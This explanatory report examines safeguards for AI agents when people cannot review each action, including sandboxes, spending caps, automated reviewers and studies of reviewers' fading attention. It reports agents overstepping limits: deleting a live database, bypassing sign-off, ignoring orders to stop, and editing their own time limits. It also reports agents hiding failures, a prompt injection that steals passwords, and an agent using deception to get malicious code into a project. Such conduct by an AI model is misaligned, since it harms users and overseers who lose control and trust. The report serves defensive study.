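# AI Safety Without Human Review of Every Action

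## What it means for safety not to depend on reviewing each action

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking a series of actions through software tools. An action, or tool call, is a step that affects something outside the agent, such as running a command, sending a message or making a payment. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* describes an agent as working in a loop in which it plans, acts, observes the result and adjusts until it finishes the task or needs a person's input, whereas a chatbot produces an answer and leaves the reader to act on it. Anthropic is the company behind the Claude models and the coding agent Claude Code.

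The obvious safeguard for an AI agent is per-action review, in which a person approves or rejects each action before it takes effect. Claude Code originally asked its user before it changed a file, ran a command or used the network. But agents now take far more actions than anyone can check one at a time, and there is good evidence that people approve most requests without much attention. Researchers and companies have therefore turned to other safeguards: limits on what an agent can reach, rules on where information may flow, mathematical proofs, readable records, ways to stop and undo actions, automated checks, and training that makes the model more careful. The question for each is how much protection remains when no person examines the individual action.

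### One coding task, step by step

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a web shop's date calculations, which are failing a test. The request goes to a language model along with a list of tools for reading files, editing files, running commands and fetching web pages. The model can use a tool only by writing text that names the tool and its inputs. Ordinary software, called the harness, turns that text into a command, runs it and passes the result back to the model.

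The first tool call runs the tests. The error message points to an open-source library, so the second call fetches the library's README, its page of instructions. Somebody has added a sentence telling readers to send the file with their cloud passwords to a certain address to confirm their licence before building. This is a prompt injection, an instruction hidden in material an agent reads and meant to divert the agent from its user's task. A connector to the code-hosting site GitHub can pass every malware check and still load a poisoned README into the model's working text, according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*.

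The model receives the README in the same stream of text as the developer's request and may treat it as another instruction. If it does, the third tool call reads the password file and posts it to a stranger's server, which takes about a second. The fourth corrects the date calculation. The fifth runs the tests again, they pass, and the agent reports success. The developer wanted every action except the third.

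### In the loop, on the loop, after the fact

A developer who is "in the loop" sees the third command in a dialog box, and nothing runs until they answer. A developer "on the loop" watches the commands scroll past and can interrupt. With human audit after the fact, the developer reads the log the next morning. The passwords have leaked by then, but the developer can still cancel them and drop the library.

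Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace "human in the loop" to aviation, where the person prevents accidents; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises the use of force; and machine learning, where the person's responses help train the system. Because of these mixed origins, people use the terms loosely. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define them more exactly, by the person's causal role rather than their position. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without their contribution, and on the loop if the process produces its output by default but the person could step in to prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux call the first a gate and the second a switch.

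On an old scale of automation levels, a computer at level 5 carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while a computer at level 6 goes ahead unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. The two screens might look almost the same, but if the operator falls asleep, only the level 6 computer will act.

Real deployments mix these arrangements. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) studied the repeating routines that developers write for coding agents and found that 36% included human approval, concentrated on actions that were destructive, financial, external or in live systems. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) lists three key practices for people who oversee agents: auditing after the fact, real-time monitoring and steering. None requires a person to approve each step.

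### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, make a different distinction, between control and oversight, which policy documents often treat as synonyms. Control aims to prevent failure and takes place before or during operation, at the level of machines and operators. Oversight either takes place at the level of policy and governance or reviews what has already happened. It is used to find failures, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid the next one. Under these definitions, the developer's dialog box is control and the morning's reading of the log is oversight. Red-teaming, in which testers attack a system before its release, is also oversight, because the testers only find the weakness and somebody else has to fix it. Manheim and Homewood conclude that oversight can prevent a failure only through some control.

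They call the two together "supervision". Most other writers use "oversight" for any human supervision of a system, including setting rules, sampling, auditing and stopping it. This report uses that wider meaning except when discussing their distinction.

Their example of control with no person watching is fuel injection in a car. The injectors work too quickly for anyone to approve each pulse or catch a bad one. Engineers keep the system safe by working out what it may do and programming those limits into it before the engine starts.

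This works because engineers understand engines. Manheim and Homewood argue that fixed limits are enough on their own only where designers have formalised all the relevant systems and the situations in which the limits must hold. Control theory likewise requires a known system and sufficient feedback. A coding agent with command-line access meets neither condition very well. Manheim and Homewood think watching it in real time is not much of an alternative, since even the people developing a complex program often do not understand what a change to it will do.

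The agent is too fast and opaque to supervise step by step, and too open-ended to constrain completely. A partial solution is to constrain something narrower than the task. Although nobody can list every harmful command, an administrator can list the few servers a machine may connect to, and that restriction applies whatever command the model produces. It would have stopped the stolen passwords from leaving the machine, but not the agent from deleting the web shop's own files. Manheim and Homewood remain pessimistic about the general case, and advise against relying on either control or oversight for many of the autonomous systems now proposed, whose risks nobody can list in advance.

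### A test for safeguards

The fuel injector example suggests a test for any safeguard, which is whether it would still limit harm if nobody looked at any individual action. A safeguard that passes is review-independent. We can apply the test by imagining a week in which every action goes through unread and comparing the likely damage with and without the safeguard.

Safety that relies on a permission prompt still depends on someone reviewing each action, because the prompt limits nothing if the developer clicks "allow" without reading. The prompt does work if the developer walks away from the keyboard, since the command waits for approval, though all work stops in the meantime. According to Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, the boundary around the working folder in manual mode is itself a prompt, so a shell command that the user approves can write anywhere the user's account can.

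A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that restricts which files and networks a program can reach. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes one for Claude Code in which the operating system enforces the restrictions on the agent's commands and any programs they start. The agent can change files only in its working folder and can connect only to approved servers. In the coding task, the third command might still read the passwords, but the attempt to post them would fail whether or not anyone had noticed the README, so this protection does not depend on reviewing each action.

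This sandbox still asks the user for permission when the agent tries to reach a new server. A sandbox makes safety independent of review only to the extent that a user can't let the agent out by carelessly approving a request. Anthropic has since acknowledged that a persuasive prompt injection or a tired user's click can get a command to run outside Claude Code's sandbox. The original version of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, ran entirely inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own file system, and no component had the authority to grant an exception.

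A spending cap is a simpler safeguard that limits losses even if nobody reviews each payment. If a payment provider refuses anything beyond $200 a day, and a fault goes unnoticed for five days, the loss is at most $1,000. The cap does not prevent wrong payments within the limit, or harms that involve no payment, such as a leaked password.

An audit log fails the test on its own, because it limits nothing unless a person or program acts on it. Even someone who reads the log may miss the event. Anthropic observes that once a poisoned page has steered an agent into sending data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call. Manheim and Homewood give an example of oversight that repairs: banks sometimes detect a fraud late and still reverse the transaction. A program can scan the log for unusual totals and then cut off the agent's access without a human reader, but then the automatic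 cut-off passes the test, and the log only supplies its data.

Whether a stop button depends on reviewing each action is determined by what leads someone to press it. Approval prompts and pause buttons work only if users recognise a mistake and step in before its consequences spread, as the Social Science Research Council put it when announcing a discussion of Passi and Singh's work. If the developer has to spot the bad command as it scrolls by, the button still relies on action-by-action review and is useless against a theft that takes one second. But an operator may also press it without reviewing any actions, because the cloud bill has tripled or customers have started to complain. The button limits further damage from slow, visible harms like these.

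The hardest case is the automated reviewer, a program, often another AI model, that allows or blocks each proposed action in place of a person. This has been the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans since 14 August 2026. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier that checks every tool call and aims to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's environment. It technically passes the test, since no person reviews each action. But safety still depends on judging each action correctly, so the reviewer's mistakes remain the weak point. Claude Code also returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session. It therefore still relies on human attention at that point, whereas a reviewer that halted the agent instead would not.

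The test sorts safeguards by what they depend on, not by how strong they are. A badly configured sandbox passes even if it lets a harmful command through. An alert expert reviewing commands at a permission prompt fails by definition, but may catch that same command.

### Environment, interface and model

A safeguard's strength depends largely on where it is implemented. The owner could build the $200 limit into the agent's environment by giving it a prepaid card with $200 on it. The limit could also be part of the interface between the system and the world, with the harness adding up the payments and refusing any call that would bring the total above $200. Or the owner could write "do not spend more than $200" in the model's instructions, which relies on the model itself to follow the limit.

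*Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (Liu, 2026), a United Nations University report, defines the environment as the task world in which the agent acts, such as files, browsers and databases. The harness sits between the model and that environment. It determines which tools are available, which proposed actions need approval and when the agent's loop must end. Liu argues that institutions should evaluate a deployed agent's model and harness together, because the same model can be dependable in one harness and dangerous in another.

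Limits in the environment hold regardless of why the agent misbehaves. If the passwords never enter the sandbox, nothing in the README can extract them. Defences in the model shape what Anthropic calls the agent's tendencies, which can fail some of the time. On a prompt-injection benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, single attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who could adapt over 100 attempts succeeded around 5 to 6% of the time. A model's trained caution works without human review, but it does not limit the damage when it fails.

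The three sometimes overlap. Liu counts the choice of sandbox among the harness's functions, while Anthropic places sandboxes in the environment. The automated reviewer sits at the interface, where it can block a call, but it is usually a model itself and makes the same kinds of errors. For safety, a safeguard's category matters less than whether a hijacked model could get past it with persuasive text.

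### No per-action review is not the same as no people

People can shape what a system does without approving each of its actions. Baum and Laux illustrate this with an automated car. The car may ask the driver to confirm a lane change, which puts the driver in the loop. It chooses a route by itself but lets the driver override it, which puts the driver on the loop. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to confirm or override, but a person still shapes it if they can set the brakes' sensitivity in advance and revise the setting with experience. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory involvement, and think it may remain workable for AI agents that act too fast and at too large a scale for a person to oversee by reacting to events. Whether it amounts to the "meaningful human control" that some lawyers and ethicists demand is a separate dispute.

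People can also review something larger than a single action. In Claude Code's Plan Mode, the user reviews and edits the whole plan before work begins. This lets the user make a real decision about the task, but the injection in the poisoned README arrives after the user has approved the plan. Plan review therefore guards against it only if something later holds the agent to the plan.

Usage data suggest that many people choose to stop approving each action as they gain experience. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure was over 40%. The default setting required manual approval at the time, so these users had chosen to change it. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5%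 to around 9%. Anthropic interprets the two trends as a shift from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. The figures are consistent with that interpretation, but they don't show whether users interrupted at the right moments.

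## Why people cannot reliably review every action

The argument against relying on people to review every action has four premises. Agents take too many actions for people to read, and they act too fast for people to catch. Reviewers' attention fades over a long run of requests, and they often lack the knowledge or independent information to tell a harmful action from a useful one. The evidence is much better for some of these premises than for others, and a remedy for one problem can make another worse.

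### Too many actions

Suppose a company runs 50 agents that each take 400 actions a day, or 20,000 in total. At 30 seconds per action, reviewing them all would take about 167 hours every day. That would require 21 people working eight-hour shifts without taking breaks or stopping to look anything up.

Those figures are invented but plausible. Anthropic estimates that developers who use Claude Code's permission prompts make dozens or hundreds of important security decisions a day. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files, describes hundreds of prompts in a single session. A reviewer can read a one-line command in thirty seconds, but not the script that the command runs.

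The company could skip most of the checks if agents almost never made mistakes. But Matt Garman, the chief executive of Amazon Web Services (AWS), argued in December 2026 that even a very low error rate adds up. In his example, a 0.1% error rate over 1,000 steps leaves about a 35% chance of success (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS creates gateway to 'trust' AI agents*). (0.999 to the power of 1,000 is about 37%.) The calculation assumes that errors are independent and that a single error ruins the task, but a coding agent can often notice a failed test and fix its mistake. Garman also had a commercial interest in the argument, because he was launching a product that checks agents automatically. Still, at that error rate the 50 agents would take 20 wrong actions a day, and the reviewers would have to find them among 19,980 correct ones.

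A high volume of actions makes review expensive but does not by itself make it impossible. A bank might be willing to pay 21 people to check large transfers, and one person can easily approve the work of an agent that sends three invoices a week.

### Too fast to catch

On 1 August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. The firm lost more than $460 million. No AI agent was involved, but *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) cites the case as proof that a single change accepted under ordinary oversight can do severe harm.

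When software acts quickly, a person who is watching and can interrupt it will react only after much of the harm is done. Requiring a person's approval before each action avoids this, but the software must then wait, so the problem is again the time that review takes. If Knight's software had needed approval for each order, at 30 seconds apiece, it could have sent only 90 orders in those 45 minutes and would have been useless for high-speed trading.

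*When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied 695 incidents from two public databases and found 60 in which nobody had a timely chance to intervene, sometimes because the agent acted too quickly. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out afterwards. The two incident databases collect failures that reached the press, so the 60 cases show that the problem is real but not how common it is.

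An approval gate also works only if the agent can't bypass it. According to Wang and colleagues, Amazon's coding agent Kiro inherited an engineer's elevated access, bypassed the two-person sign-off for production changes and took an AWS service in mainland China offline for about thirteen hours. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it started deleting messages from the researcher's inbox and continued when told to stop. Nothing outside the model enforced the instruction to confirm.

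### Attention fades

The most direct evidence on attention comes from a study Anthropic published in August 2026, when it announced that automated review would become the default in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study in which they answered an agent's permission prompts in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, one prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it never ran anything dangerous. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour was being measured.

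Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the dangerous command. The automated reviewer blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated reviewer's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reported that the automated reviewer blocked 800 commands that human testers approved, while the testers blocked 6 that the automated reviewer allowed. By subtraction, both blocked 137 of the 143 commands that the testers blocked, and 110 commands got past both.

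| | Automated reviewer blocked | Automated reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring a person's approval as well as the program's would have stopped only six more commands, 943 instead of 937, raising the rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the program's, they should have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that the program allowed, but they caught 6. The commands that the program missed may also have been harder for people to recognise, although six cases are weak evidence.

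Anthropic ran this study on its own product, and the result supported a decision it was announcing. The testers were not protecting their own code and had nothing to lose if a command wrecked the machine, so a developer guarding a company's live database may well do better than 13.6%. But the testers knew that someone was assessing them, and the command was plainly dangerous, both of which should have helped. The published counts cover only dangerous commands, so a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people, and those who had clicked through 50 prompts before seeing theirs may have been hastier from the start.

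The study is therefore good evidence that people can miss an obvious danger in a stream of routine requests, but poor evidence of how often working developers do so. Anthropic found that manual approval also did worse in real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, where serious unintended harm was more than twice as common. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live infrastructure.

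Yan's experiment is much more favorable to human reviewers. In it, 113 participants without professional software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Some participants decided whether to approve each action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and some wrote standing rules, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions that spent money, sent or published information, deleted something or opened private data. The share of overreaching actions blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower with standing rules than with per-action approval, and 14.5 points lower than with the automated reviewer. Per-action approval therefore did slightly better than automated review, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

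The published counts also allow a rough estimate of the share of overreaching actions that people blocked. The participants who wrote rules produced 140 of them, four each, so there were 35 people and 245 overreaching actions. Of those actions, 148 went ahead, so this group blocked about 40%, and per-action approval must have blocked about 60%. That is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's study, but Yan's participants saw only 18 prompts, each prompt described the action in plain language, and everyone had practised on examples first. Even under these easier conditions, people approving each action let through about 40% of the actions that nobody had requested, though some of these may have looked like welcome help, unlike Anthropic's dangerous commands.

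The standing rules did badly because most of them only postponed the participants' decisions. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 133 of the 148 overreaching actions went ahead because a person approved them when asked.

### What people approve, reject and switch off

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. This alone is weak evidence of careless review, because most commands are harmless and a perfectly attentive reviewer would approve nearly all of them. But Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, which suggests that they may review permission prompts less carefully.

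The two rates measure different things. People reject plans when they want something different as well as when they see a danger, so the 39% figure doesn't measure how many bad plans users catch. It does show that they are willing to disagree. A plan is written in ordinary language, arrives before the work begins, and covers something the user probably has an opinion about, while a permission prompt may be the eightieth the user has seen that afternoon.

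Many users have stopped answering the prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a rule automatically allowing some shell commands. The rule covered any shell command for 5% of users. Another 43% had allowed whole programming languages such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python script can delete files or send data anywhere. That share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. About 62% of users had at some point used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permissions bypassed.

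*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* lists user review as a contributing factor in 105 of its 290 reports. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. Some of these users knew the risk but turned on "YOLO mode" (from "you only live once") because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests.

Clicking "yes" does not always mean consent. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They found that how closely people check an agent's work depends on how much they trust the agent, how important the task is, how much time they have and what could go wrong. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A tool that turns a user's tenth "yes" into a permanent rule may therefore keep allowing actions that the user approved only because they were tired.

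In June 2026, Amazon's security leadership criticised human-in-the-loop review mainly because reviewers' attention fades. The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing* reports that Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, compares overseeing agents to working in an emergency room. On the first day, a nurse responds to every alarm. After weeks of false alarms the nurse's discipline slips, and eventually a real emergency goes unanswered. Brandwine expects people who approve agents' actions to go from doing a good job to an okay job and "pretty quickly" to a poor one. Safety researchers call the general pattern normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible follows, and the shortcut becomes normal practice.

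Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end", under which the person who deployed an agent stays responsible for what it does, whether or not anyone approved each action. Google Cloud's chief operating officer, Francis deSouza, has described a similar shift in cyber defence, where people oversee an AI-led defence instead of approving actions. IBM warns that putting humans in the loop can amount to "liability laundering". These companies sell AI systems and gain when customers run them with less supervision. Brandwine's hospital comparison is also an analogy, not data on people reviewing agents.

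Amazon had added human review only three months earlier. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, reported on four serious incidents that hit the company's retail website in a single week. One involved inaccurate advice that an AI agent had drawn from an old internal wiki. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon responded by adding reviews by senior engineers for changes made with AI assistance. The two positions can be reconciled, because a senior engineer who reads a finished change judges something larger and more meaningful than someone who approves the commands that produced it, and has far fewer items to review.

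### Trusting the machine too much

People approve bad actions because they get bored, but also because they tend to believe machines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. This bias can lead to errors of omission, when a person misses a problem because the system raised no alarm, or errors of commission, when a person follows a wrong recommendation.

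The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* describes flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots failed to act on problems the automation had missed, or followed faulty prompts without cross-checking. Error rates were around 55%, even though the information that would have exposed the fault was in front of the pilots. In medicine, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which wrong advice from decision-support software raised the likelihood of an incorrect clinical judgment by 26%.

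The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. Participants corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and people with favourable attitudes to AI also corrected fewer. Permission prompts likewise make refusing more work than approving, since approving takes one click while refusing means working out what is wrong and what the agent should do instead.

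Automation bias is stronger in some settings than in others. Among the experiments in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), nine found automation bias and four did not. Many of the nine used online crowd workers, who earn more by finishing quickly and had no stake in the answers. All four that found no bias used domain experts on tasks from their own jobs, and the few of the nine that did the same found only weak effects. The role of time pressure also remains unclear, according to *Stuck on Suggestions*. Specialists who make a few decisions that matter to their own work may be quite good at resisting automation bias, so some human checks may still be useful.

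Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee the algorithms governments use in their decisions, and found that people are mostly unable to perform this oversight. Lawmakers have often assumed that they can, and Green found that policies based on this assumption lend legitimacy to faulty algorithms and let agencies and vendors shift the blame to whoever signed off.

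Green would instead make institutions responsible for showing that oversight works. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight is effective. The public could then review the agency's case and reject it. Green wrote before today's agents, about systems that mostly advise an official on one decision at a time. Reviewing one recommendation is easier for an official than reviewing 400 commands is for a developer, so the case for requiring evidence is stronger for agents.

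### Too little to judge by

Even an alert and sceptical reviewer needs enough information to judge an action. In the coding task from the previous section, the developer would see a command that sends a file to an unfamiliar address. They have not read the README containing the instruction to send it, and the prompt does not show that the instruction came from a stranger. They could work this out by investigating, but from the prompt alone they have to guess whether the web shop's build needs that connection.

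*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that when production systems ask for approval, they mostly show the raw command on a single line. They reserve more informative displays, such as a before-and-after comparison or a summary of the plan, for file edits and plan approvals. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* counts 31 reports in which users approved a prompt that did not make clear how the action would affect their files. One prompt asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks like an ordinary installation step, but approving it runs whatever the script contains.

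Reviewers cannot always rely on an agent's explanation of its actions. Mitchell and colleagues point to evidence that agents sometimes give reasons that did not drive their actions, or write reports that conceal failures. A reviewer who checks an action only against the agent's explanation has no independent evidence and is judging whether the explanation is persuasive, which it can be even when it comes from a poisoned README.

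In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how well programmers catch defects that nothing points out to them. They gave 36 people small Python tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect but still passed the automatic checks, which the participants knew covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of these 71 tasks. When they missed it and rated their confidence, 79% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, so asking reviewers if they are sure is not a useful safeguard.

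Skill helped a good deal. Beginners resolved 17% of the hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People who recognised the defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, while those who missed it spent 5.8. Judging a finished function takes longer than judging one command, so these times can't directly replace the 30 seconds in the earlier calculation, but they suggest that 30 seconds is too low an estimate whenever an action contains real code.

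Reviewers' knowledge also fades without practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called the "ironies of automation". An operator who supervises a machine instead of doing the routine work loses the practice that supervision requires, and so is least ready to step in when the machine fails. The World Economic Forum's essay gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years checking AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and may become worse at noticing when someone has strategically left out a clause. Nobody has yet followed reviewers of AI agents for long enough to say how quickly their skills decline.

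Organisations can also leave capable reviewers without the means to act. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, argue that oversight exists in name only when reviewers lack time, evidence or authority. A reviewer may recognise a bad command but have nobody to report it to, or have a manager who counts the delay against them.

### How much of this is bad design?

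Mitchell and colleagues accept most of this evidence but conclude that people fail at review partly because developers and employers have made it so hard. They argue that companies have designed agents around the agent's requirements rather than the overseer's. The same person has to pursue their own goal, approve steps, check results and foresee side effects, using an interface that supports none of this well. Prolonged use of the agent then erodes their judgment.

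Proposals for improving review include changes to both the software and the workplace. A tool could ask reviewers to record their own view before showing the agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't influence it. It could also present a completed batch of related actions for review, after a program has checked anything that doesn't require judgment. Employers could limit the length of shifts, rotate staff, have people regularly do the work without AI, and make sure reviewers don't benefit from approving actions.

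Employers could also plant known errors to measure how many their reviewers catch, which is essentially what Anthropic did with its 1,053 testers. They could then send people who miss the errors for a break or retraining. Mitchell and colleagues admit that such monitoring is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data.

They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents just as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the user to authorise an action within a long plan that is already under way. Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. They agree in part, but explanations can themselves be wrong or anchor the reader, they argue, and no interface eliminates the fatigue of a long session. They also worry about a feedback loop,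 though it is still a hypothesis. If developers train models on user approval, approval from a tired user counts as success, and training may come to favour confident summaries that are easy to skim.

Their position paper doesn't test the proposed package on people who supervise agents, but other studies suggest that some of it would work. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, participants resolved 28% of hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions turned out. They caught half of the hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 in 11 when a correct task came in between. A planted error may therefore sharpen attention only briefly. Yan's 60% and the 39% rejection rate for plans suggest that people do better with fewer, more readable requests.

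The limits on attention and knowledge are at least partly fixable, but nearly every remedy makes review slower. If recording a judgment first and looking at independent evidence raised the time per action from 30 seconds to two minutes, the company with 50 agents would need about 667 hours of review a day instead of 167. The 83 people hired to do this would know little about the tasks they reviewed, and rotating them to keep them fresh would leave them knowing even less.

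People can review actions well only if they review far fewer of them. If the company sent them one action in a hundred, they would have 200 a day. Spending five minutes on each would take about 17 hours in total, which is a reasonable workload for three people. The other 19,800 actions would go ahead unread, so the company would depend on the method used to select the 200 and on limits to the damage the rest could do.

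## The case for human review and what the law requires

If people can review only 200 of a company's 20,000 daily actions, someone has to choose which 200, and that choice depends on what a person adds to a decision. Defenders of human review give four main reasons for it: written rules miss unforeseen cases, some actions are irreversible, someone must be answerable for the outcome, and the people affected deserve to be heard by a person. These reasons support different amounts of review, and lawmakers have acted on some more than others.

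### Cases that no rule foresaw

Suppose a web shop lets an agent cancel any order still unpaid after an hour. One morning the payment provider's records fail, and every order looks unpaid. The agent follows the rule exactly and cancels 600 orders. A person would know that customers don't all stop paying at once, and would look for a fault.

Passi and Singh argue that people who use agents delegate discretion as well as action. The user states a goal, and the agent decides how to pursue it, filling any gaps with its own assumptions. They give the example of the AI Scientist, a research system that the company Sakana AI introduced in 2024. When its experiments exceeded a time limit, the system tried to extend the limit by editing the code, although it should have made the experiments faster. A researcher who had to approve that edit would probably have refused.

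But both problems have better remedies than having a person approve each action. Sakana's team could have enforced the time limit somewhere the system couldn't edit. In the shop, a reviewer looking at one cancellation would see an unpaid order and a correct response. The fault shows up only in the total, so a program that pauses the agent after 50 cancellations in an hour would catch it sooner. Somebody would then have to work out what had gone wrong, and human judgment is hard to replace for that task. The argument from novel cases therefore supports calling a person when something unusual happens, if a program can recognise it as unusual.

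### Actions that cannot be undone

If an agent makes a bad edit to a file with a backup, someone can restore the file the next day, but a review the next day is too late if the agent has deleted the only copy. A short delay does a small, known amount of harm, which may be far less than the harm from an irreversible mistake.

Suppose that stopping for approval costs $2 in staff time and delay, and that the reviewer catches half of all errors. If a wrong deletion costs $10,000, review saves an average of $5,000 per error, so it is worth the $2 when the agent gets more than one deletion in 2,500 wrong. If a mistake costs only $20 to reverse, review is worth the $2 only when more than one action in five is wrong. Even a mediocre reviewer can therefore be worth having for a few irreversible actions, though paying a much better one to check routine edits would waste money.

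However, waiting for approval is sometimes riskier than acting. An agent defending a network may need to disconnect a compromised machine before an attacker copies its data. Engineers can also reduce the need for advance approval by making some actions reversible, for example by keeping backups or holding payments for a day. And a label such as "irreversible" is hard to apply consistently. An ordinary email is irreversible once it has been read, but few companies would want a person to approve every email an agent sends.

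### The attempt that a maintainer refused

A serious incident in July 2026 provides evidence for human review at important points. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. It deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions directed at real people and organisations, across 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

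In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used deception to win approval. A maintainer, one of the people who decide which contributions the project accepts, refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

This was a form of per-action review, and it worked. But the maintainer was in a very different position from a developer clicking through permission prompts. The maintainer was judging a complete proposed change to a familiar project, had the authority to reject it, and had no interest in helping the agent finish its task. Nobody at AISI was approving the agents' individual actions. The unauthorised activity occurred between 25 and 28 July, and AISI discovered it when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert.

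A single refusal is too little evidence to tell how often maintainers would catch such attempts. AISI concluded that in several cases the margin was narrow and rested on "human vigilance rather than a technical barrier". It is now adding tighter network controls and monitoring that can block out-of-scope actions as they happen. That seems sensible, because a network restriction can protect everyone the agents might otherwise contact, not just one maintainer's project. AISI also cautions that the test conditions partly enabled the behaviour, and that it can't yet tell when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world.

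### Someone to answer for the outcome

A company can't discipline a language model, and a court can't fine one. If a named person makes each decision, the victim of a mistake knows whom to hold responsible. Accountability may also make reviewers more careful. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

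The strongest objection is that a company can put a person in the loop mainly to take the blame. Such a person is called a "moral crumple zone" because they protect the organisation as the front of a car protects its passengers by crumpling in a crash. Passi and Singh warn that this can happen to users of agents. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it assured users that "you're always in control". Passi and Singh object that this assurance makes the user the responsible party.

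Passi and Singh drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory to identify four conditions for effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the system can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the user can see enough of what it is doing.
- **Control:** the user can actually change its behaviour.
- **Intervention:** the user can act before a small error becomes a serious failure.

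Intervention depends on the other three. A clerk can meet none of the four conditions and still have their name on every approval.

Passi and Singh propose dividing responsibility between the companies that build agents and the organisations that deploy them. Builders would make it easier to trace an agent's results to the work that produced them. Deployers would assign oversight only to people with enough time, training, authority and expertise, and would secure access to records and an independent review after an incident. They aim to slow the agent down at a few well-chosen points, because an agent loses much of its value if its user has to review everything.

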